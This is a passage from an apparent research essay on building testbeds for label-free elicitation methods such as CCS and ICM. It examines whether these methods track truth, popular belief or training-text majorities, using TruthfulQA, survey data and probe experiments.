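Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" and true but irrelevant answers as true, which raised the small models' scores. Among informative answers, about one in five was true at every model size. The larger GPT-3 models answered more questions and were about as accurate when they did, so the fall in true answers from 37.0% to 20.4% overstates how much they learned to give false answers rather than true ones. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which measured the probabilities they assigned to true and false reference answers.

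By early 2022, this trend had reversed in some newer models. The largest models from Anthropic, the largest InstructGPT models from OpenAI and the largest version of DeepMind's Gopher were more truthful than smaller ones of the same kind. Anthropic's larger models still did worse than its smaller ones unless the company had trained them to behave as though they had a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers. In Anthropic's case, later training clearly changed m while the pretraining text stayed the same.

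None of these results describes current models, which have had far more training after pretraining. A high TruthfulQA score today would also be hard to interpret, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and a model may have seen them. Such a score would be even weaker evidence about t than GPT-3's errors were.

### Four combinations

Majorities among people and in text can combine in four ways. In two of them, most of the public gives the expert answer, so the competing answer is a popular error but not the lay view as defined here. The table lists the competing answer as the "popular error" in every row and gives a candidate question for each combination.

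| Question | Majority among people | Majority in text | Evidence about people | Evidence about text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis? | popular error | popular error | guess | guess |
| Is GM food unsafe to eat? | popular error | expert view | survey, for one wording | guess |
| Does fluoride cause cancer? | expert view | popular error | guess | documents labelled by a model |
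| Does the Sun go round the Earth? | expert view | expert view | guess | claims extracted by a program |

No row has evidence about both people's opinions and the text. The text evidence on fluoride is Jia and colleagues' estimate from Dolma and RedPajama, and on the Sun it is Gordon and Van Durme's count of extracted claims. For GM food, news coverage suggests that the text may favour the expert view, but the published counts don't show whether it does.

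Some of these placements could easily change. When Pew offered a "neither better nor worse" option, the expert answer was the most common, so GM food would move to the last row if the text does favour the expert view. GPT-3's false answer about cracking knuckles suggests that the text repeats the myth, but many web pages also debunk it, so the question may belong in the second row.

The easiest way to complete a row would be to start with a claim whose text has already been labelled. Estimating t means retrieving and labelling documents for each claim, whereas a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is enough for a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Jia and colleagues have already retrieved and labelled documents for 12 medical claims, so a single poll that used their wording could show where all 12 belong.

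## Which gap a test of label-free elicitation needs

Once researchers know which answer to a question people and the training text tend to favor, they have to decide whether to include it in the testbed. Three positions are defensible, and each rests on a different view of the test's purpose.

### Three positions

One position is that the survey gap is enough. Developers want label-free elicitation to replace human supervisors, and supervisors drawn from the public would mark many lay answers as true. If 57% of labellers think GM food is unsafe, a majority vote among enough of them will almost always produce the wrong label. A method that gives the expert answer is then more accurate than the labels it would replace, and a developer choosing between the two may not care why.

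Wen and colleagues report a result of this kind. They showed pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was by the man. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while their label-free method reached about 80%, the same as training on the true answers. (The annotators may just have been guessing, though, which is different from sharing a mistaken belief.)

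This argument is stronger when a method fails than when it succeeds. A method that gives the lay answer is wrong however little text supports that answer, but one that gives the expert answer may only have learned it from expert text.

The second position is that the training text has to favour the lay view. A model can absorb a popular view only if people write it down. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a model predicting internet text would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups and cultures. A method that searches for a coherent set of answers could settle on one of these belief systems. If most of the text supports the experts, the test leaves out this danger, which it was built to detect.

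The weakness is that a model can also learn what the public thinks from debunkings and news reports, so it might predict the lay answer to every question in a testbed even though t is low on all of them.

According to the third position, neither share is enough. A label-free method uses only prompts and what the model computes from them, so its result depends on how salient truth and the lay view are inside the model. That salience could differ between two models trained on the same text, or between two prompts given to the same model. But "salience" can become a name for whatever the method happened to find, so it explains a result only if someone has measured it separately.

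### Probes that find the most prominent feature

Much of the evidence concerns contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced. CCS answers each question with both "Yes" and "No" and records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for each version. A probe (a small classifier) converts the activations into p₊ and p₋, the probabilities that "Yes" and "No" are the true answer. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

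loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when the probe assigns one of the answers a probability of zero.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can bring this loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h then has a loss of zero. The property could be "the true answer is yes", "most people would answer yes" or "the question has an even number of letters". The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them or that the simple probes used in practice can represent them.

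Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds by giving film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and two simpler label-free methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The simpler methods separated the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, depending on their random starting values.

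In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of Alice, supposedly an expert whom everyone copies. Her opinion was randomly positive or negative, and the methods predicted it instead of the review's content. This resembles a test for popular beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

A third version avoids that problem by not stating Alice's opinion on the final example. In the earlier examples, she gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. The simpler methods were accurate on companies too. The evidence that label-free methods pick up a systematic mistaken view is therefore weaker than the evidence that they pick up inserted words.

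In a post on the Alignment Forum, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to a lay–expert test. They built a set of claims that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They wanted to show that CCS would discover those beliefs, but got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They suggest several possible reasons, including a bug and a model too weak to detect the pattern. Most of them still thought their hypothesis was 90–95% likely to be correct, but this experiment didn't support it, so their confidence must come from their other arguments.

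Their result on TruthfulQA, the collection of popular errors, is the most useful for choosing between the three positions. With a plain prompt, the methods had poor accuracy on Chinchilla. Accuracy improved when the prompt began with instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths, whether or not the prompt attributed those instructions to a fictional professor. Farquhar and colleagues call such details irrelevant, but a warning about myths seems relevant to a test of popular errors. Public opinion and the training text were the same under every prompt, so neither s nor t can explain the change. In the other models they tested, the differences between prompts were less systematic.

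### Features that occur in real data

Canavan and colleagues tested more methods on less artificial data, using the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. Some methods use prompts, such as bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model labels some examples, those labels go into the next prompt, and the process repeats. Others, including CCS and principal component analysis (PCA), fit probes. PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The researchers also trained a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and combined many probes into ensembles.

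They first used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They chose one of the two solutions at random and gave it an extra feature. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a professor agreed with the chosen solution. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the solution had extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was in a different tense.

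Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. That is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so they inferred their ranking of the features from the same results it is supposed to explain.

The professor's influence is also a problem for lay–expert testbeds. Text usually attributes the expert view to people like professors, so a method that follows authority would pass the test without tracking truth. It would fail only on questions where the authorities were wrong, and a testbed that uses expert opinion as its answer key treats them as right on every question.

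The other two datasets already contained competing features. LIAR consists of political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method agreed more with the leaning labels when the prompt asked for political leaning, and all except the ensembles of PCA probes still did when it asked for factual correctness. The result was similar for Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting agreed with the toxicity labels about as much as with the explicitness labels, or more.

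LIAR is the closest of these to a lay–expert test, because a political leaning is associated with a pattern of beliefs. However, a statement's wording often reveals its leaning, while checking the statement may require facts that a small model never learned. Missing facts could therefore explain some of the low agreement with factual correctness. The fair comparison is with a probe trained on the correct labels, since no label-free method can find what the model doesn't represent.

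None of the datasets isolates human beliefs, although the overview of the work lists them first among the features that might outweigh truth. The professor is one invented person, political leaning is not a majority view, and toxicity is not a belief.

### What the success on TruthfulQA shows

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), Wen and colleagues' search for consistent, mutually predictable marks, has the best published result on popular errors. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA after fine-tuning on marks from different sources, and that of a CCS probe.

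| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the correct labels | 92.0% |
| Fine-tuning on ICM's labels | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's labels | 81.9% |
| CCS probe | 63.0% |

The base model was right about 60% of the time when asked directly. ICM did not mark most of the popular errors as true. It could have done this by tracking truth, by favouring answers that sound expert, or by following the majority view in the training text.

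In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) show that TruthfulQA's correct answers can often be identified from their wording alone. They used a newer version of the benchmark, which has 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A simple classifier given six surface features of an answer, such as its length, hedging words and number of negations, but not the question, could tell correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time. Leaving out the number of negations reduced this to 62.5%. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a small language model given only the answers reached 83%.

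These classifiers learned from labels, so the figures don't show that ICM used the same cues. But a set of marks that calls negative, hedged answers true would be easy to predict, and ICM rewards predictability. Such simple surface cues can't account for 90.9% accuracy by themselves, though they could have helped the search move towards the right set. The gap between ICM and GPT-4o also fits this explanation, because GPT-4o judged each answer separately, while ICM compared many answers at once and could have picked up a style they shared. The gap fits equally well with the base model containing more knowledge than GPT-4o's direct answers reveal.

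Namjoo and colleagues warn that negation is often appropriate in an answer to a myth. "Nothing happens" is the right answer to many questions about superstitions, so removing every such cue might also remove some of what the benchmark should measure. They dropped the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. In the remaining 476 pairs, the six features identified the correct answer only 52.2% of the time.

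They then trained classifiers on representations from nine language models and tested them on 131 new questions whose false answers were written in the style of TruthfulQA's true ones. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B answered 26.7% of these questions correctly after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the reduced one. The improvement was statistically significant for five of the nine models. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers, the difference was not significant for any model. Running ICM on the 476 pairs and the 131 style-reversed ones would show whether ICM depends on style, but no published study seems to have done this.

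Whether ICM followed the majority view in the text is harder to determine, because Llama's training text is secret. It may include TruthfulQA's answers. Wen and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the base model did badly when asked directly. But their method assumes that a model can contain knowledge that direct questions don't bring out, and that would apply to memorised answers too. Researchers could repeat the experiment on a model with public training text, such as Olmo 3, and compare ICM's accuracy on questions with high and low t.

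An accuracy of 90.9% leaves about 91 errors among the 1,000 test claims. Wen and colleagues also found that ICM's labels trained better models than equally accurate labels with random mistakes, which suggests that ICM's mistakes follow some pattern that fits what the model has already learned. If the mistakes were concentrated on questions where the text favours the popular error, that would be evidence that ICM partly follows the text.

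Another of their experiments supports the view that salience is what matters. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then used ICM to pick the better poem in each pair without stating the preference in the prompt. ICM did no better than chance. It can fail to find even a simple, perfectly consistent rule if the model doesn't connect that rule with the question in the prompt.

### Separating truth from likely and popular answers

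A method that appears to find truth may only be finding text to which the model assigns high probability. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) controls for this with 10,000 pieces of text that state no facts and end in the token a Llama model ranked either most likely or 100th most likely. Because the texts state no facts, a probe trained on them learns to recognise likely text but learns nothing about truth. If this probe and a label-free method chose the same answers in a lay–expert testbed, the label-free method might be tracking likelihood too.

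They also used negation to separate truth from likelihood. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave the statement. With "not" added, the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely ending after "The city of Paris is not in". A method that does well on both kinds of statement can't rely on likelihood alone.

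These controls address the likelihood of a particular string, which depends on its wording as well as on how common the view is. The statements are also uncontroversial, so they can't be used to separate truth from popular belief, but the same idea can be extended to do so. Marks and Tegmark recommend combining a dataset in which an unwanted feature agrees with truth with one in which it opposes truth. For popular belief, these would be questions the public gets right and questions it gets wrong.

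A testbed for probes must include both questions the public gets right and questions it gets wrong. CCS divides claims into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so researchers normally label the groups in whichever way gives the higher accuracy. If a testbed contains only questions the public gets wrong, with two opposite claims for each, the claim the public accepts is always false and the one it rejects is always true. A probe that followed the lay view perfectly would then score 0%, and the researcher would reverse its labels, raising its final score to 100%.

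The remedy is to choose the direction on separate questions where the public and experts agree, then keep it for the questions where they disagree. Farquhar and colleagues did something similar in the experiment with Alice and the companies when they used only the topics other than companies to decide which direction meant "correct".

The questions used to fit the probe should also include both ones the public gets right and ones it gets wrong. If the public is wrong on a fraction d of them, and true and false claims are equally common on both kinds of question, the correlation between truth and popular belief is 1 − 2d. This correlation is −1 when the public is wrong on every question and zero when the public is wrong on half.

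### Measuring salience before the test

One way to measure salience is to calculate ICM's score without running its search. The score is the sum of each mark's log probability given all the other marks. A testbed's builders know the true marks and, from surveys, the popular ones, so they can calculate the score for both sets.

Suppose a model gives each of 200 marks a probability of 0.8 under the true set and 0.9 under the popular set. The popular set then scores higher by 200 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8), or about 24. The scoring rule would therefore be at fault if ICM returned the popular set. ICM could return the true set only if its search missed the higher-scoring popular set, so a more thorough search might fail.

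For probes, Marks and Tegmark treat a feature as salient when the activations vary widely along its direction. A researcher could use the known labels to find the directions for truth and popular belief, then compare the variation along each. For CCS, this comparison would give a real prediction about which direction the method finds. For PCA, the prediction would nearly restate the method, because PCA finds the direction with the most variation.

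### A test that measures all three

The three positions conflict less than they seem to, because each quantity measures something different. The survey share shows whether ordinary human labellers would get a question wrong, and salience shows whether the method faced a strong competing answer. The text share shows whether the method could succeed by repeating the answer more common in the training text.

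A researcher could therefore estimate s, t and m for each candidate question and choose a set in which s and t are uncorrelated. The set should include questions that most people answer correctly. For these, "lay answer" means the popular error that competes with the expert answer. Most people can be right or wrong on a question, and so can most of the text. If the set has equal numbers of questions for all four combinations, then truth, majority opinion and the majority of the text are uncorrelated with one another.

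The next table shows how often a method would give the lay answer if it followed only one of these three, along with invented results for a real method.

| Most people | Most text | Follows truth | Follows people | Follows text | Invented results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lay | lay | 0% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| expert | lay | 0% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| lay | expert | 0% | 100% | 0% | 15% |
| expert | expert | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

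The pattern of results can distinguish a method that follows people from one that follows text, but overall accuracy can't, because both methods would be right half the time. In the invented results, changing the majority in the text from expert to lay raises the share of lay answers by 55 percentage points (from 15% to 70%, and from 10% to 65%). Making the same change among people raises it by only 5. This method would be 85% accurate on a testbed made up entirely of questions from the third row and 30% accurate on one made up entirely of questions from the first row, even though both testbeds would have a lay majority in the surveys.

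Suppose the researcher has 100 questions, with 40 in the first row, 40 in the last and 10 in each of the other two, and ignores the training text. The method gives the lay answer on 59% of the questions where most people hold the lay view and on 21% of the rest. Most of this 38-point difference comes from the text, but all of it appears to come from public opinion.

A regression uses the actual shares instead of majorities:

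lay choice = b₀ + b₁s + b₂t + b₃m + error

Lay choice is 1 if the method gives the lay answer and 0 if it gives the expert one. Each coefficient estimates how much the chance of a lay answer changes with one share while the others stay fixed. A method that tracked truth perfectly would never give the lay answer, so its coefficients would be zero. The regression should also include differences between the two answers in length, hedging and negation, unless the researcher has already matched the answers on these features.

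It is best to run the regression both with and without m. The training text affects m, so including m removes the part of the text's influence that already shows in the model's direct answers. If the coefficient of t falls from 0.55 to 0.10 when m is added, the method mostly reproduces those answers. If it stays near 0.55, the method's results track the text in ways that direct questions don't reveal.

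Errors in the estimates are a bigger problem. If half of the variation in the measured values of t is noise, a true coefficient of 0.55 will appear as about 0.28 when t is unrelated to the other predictors. If s and t are correlated, some of the lost effect will show up in the coefficient on s. Since t is much harder to measure than s, a study that doesn't correct for this error would tend to overestimate how much surveys matter.

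The number of questions also limits what the test can show. With 50 questions for each combination in the invented example, the estimated effect of the text would be 55 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The estimated effect of public opinion would be 5 points with the same margin, so the true effect could be zero. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,000 questions. Any correlation between s and t increases the number needed for the same precision. A correlation of 0.6, as in the example with 100 questions, requires about 1.6 times as many questions, and a correlation of 0.9 requires about five times as many.

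Even these margins assume that the method labels each question separately, but ICM and CCS label a whole batch together. An average of 50% lay answers could mean that each run gives the lay answer to about half the questions, or that half the runs give it to every question and the rest to none. In the experiment with Alice and the companies, CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values split in this second way, with almost half giving Alice's wrong answers. Researchers should repeat the test with different random starts and different batches, and report each run's result as well as the average.

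### Choosing questions by the model's own answers

Skipping the surveys and the corpus, and keeping the questions that the model answers with the lay view when asked directly, can make a useless method look effective. This selection does ensure that the model has some tendency to give the wrong answer. TruthfulQA used GPT-3's answers to filter its questions in a similar way.

Suppose a model gives the lay answer 20% of the time on each of 1,000 questions. A researcher asks each question once and keeps the roughly 200 that receive a lay answer. A method that only asks these questions again will get the lay answer on about 40 of them. The rate of lay answers on the kept questions falls from 100% to 20%, even though nothing has improved. Asking each question many times reduces this problem, and using one set of answers to choose the questions and a fresh set to measure m removes it.

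Fresh answers don't remove all the circularity. If the questions are chosen from one model's mistakes, that model will look worse on them than other models of the same quality. Finding that a label-free method follows the model's own view would also be unsurprising, because the researcher would have left out the questions on which that view was correct.

A researcher could instead choose the questions with a separate model or corpus. For example, they could select questions by their text shares in an open corpus, then test a model that had no part in the selection. The separate model or corpus will still resemble the tested model's training text, since both draw heavily on the web. This resemblance is useful because it lets the selection capture the popular views that models share. The selection has to be independent only of the tested model's chance errors and peculiarities.

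The drawback is that some of the chosen questions may be easy for the tested model. The model's answer share can then be a predictor in the regression instead of a condition for including a question.

Choosing questions without looking at the model ignores how strongly the lay view stands out inside it, which may be the most relevant information if that is the danger. A stress test can reasonably use questions where the lay view stands out in the model, because it only has to show whether a method can fail. Canavan and colleagues added distracting features to their prompts for the same reason. But the failure rate on such questions can't be used to estimate how often the method would fail on questions chosen without looking at the model.
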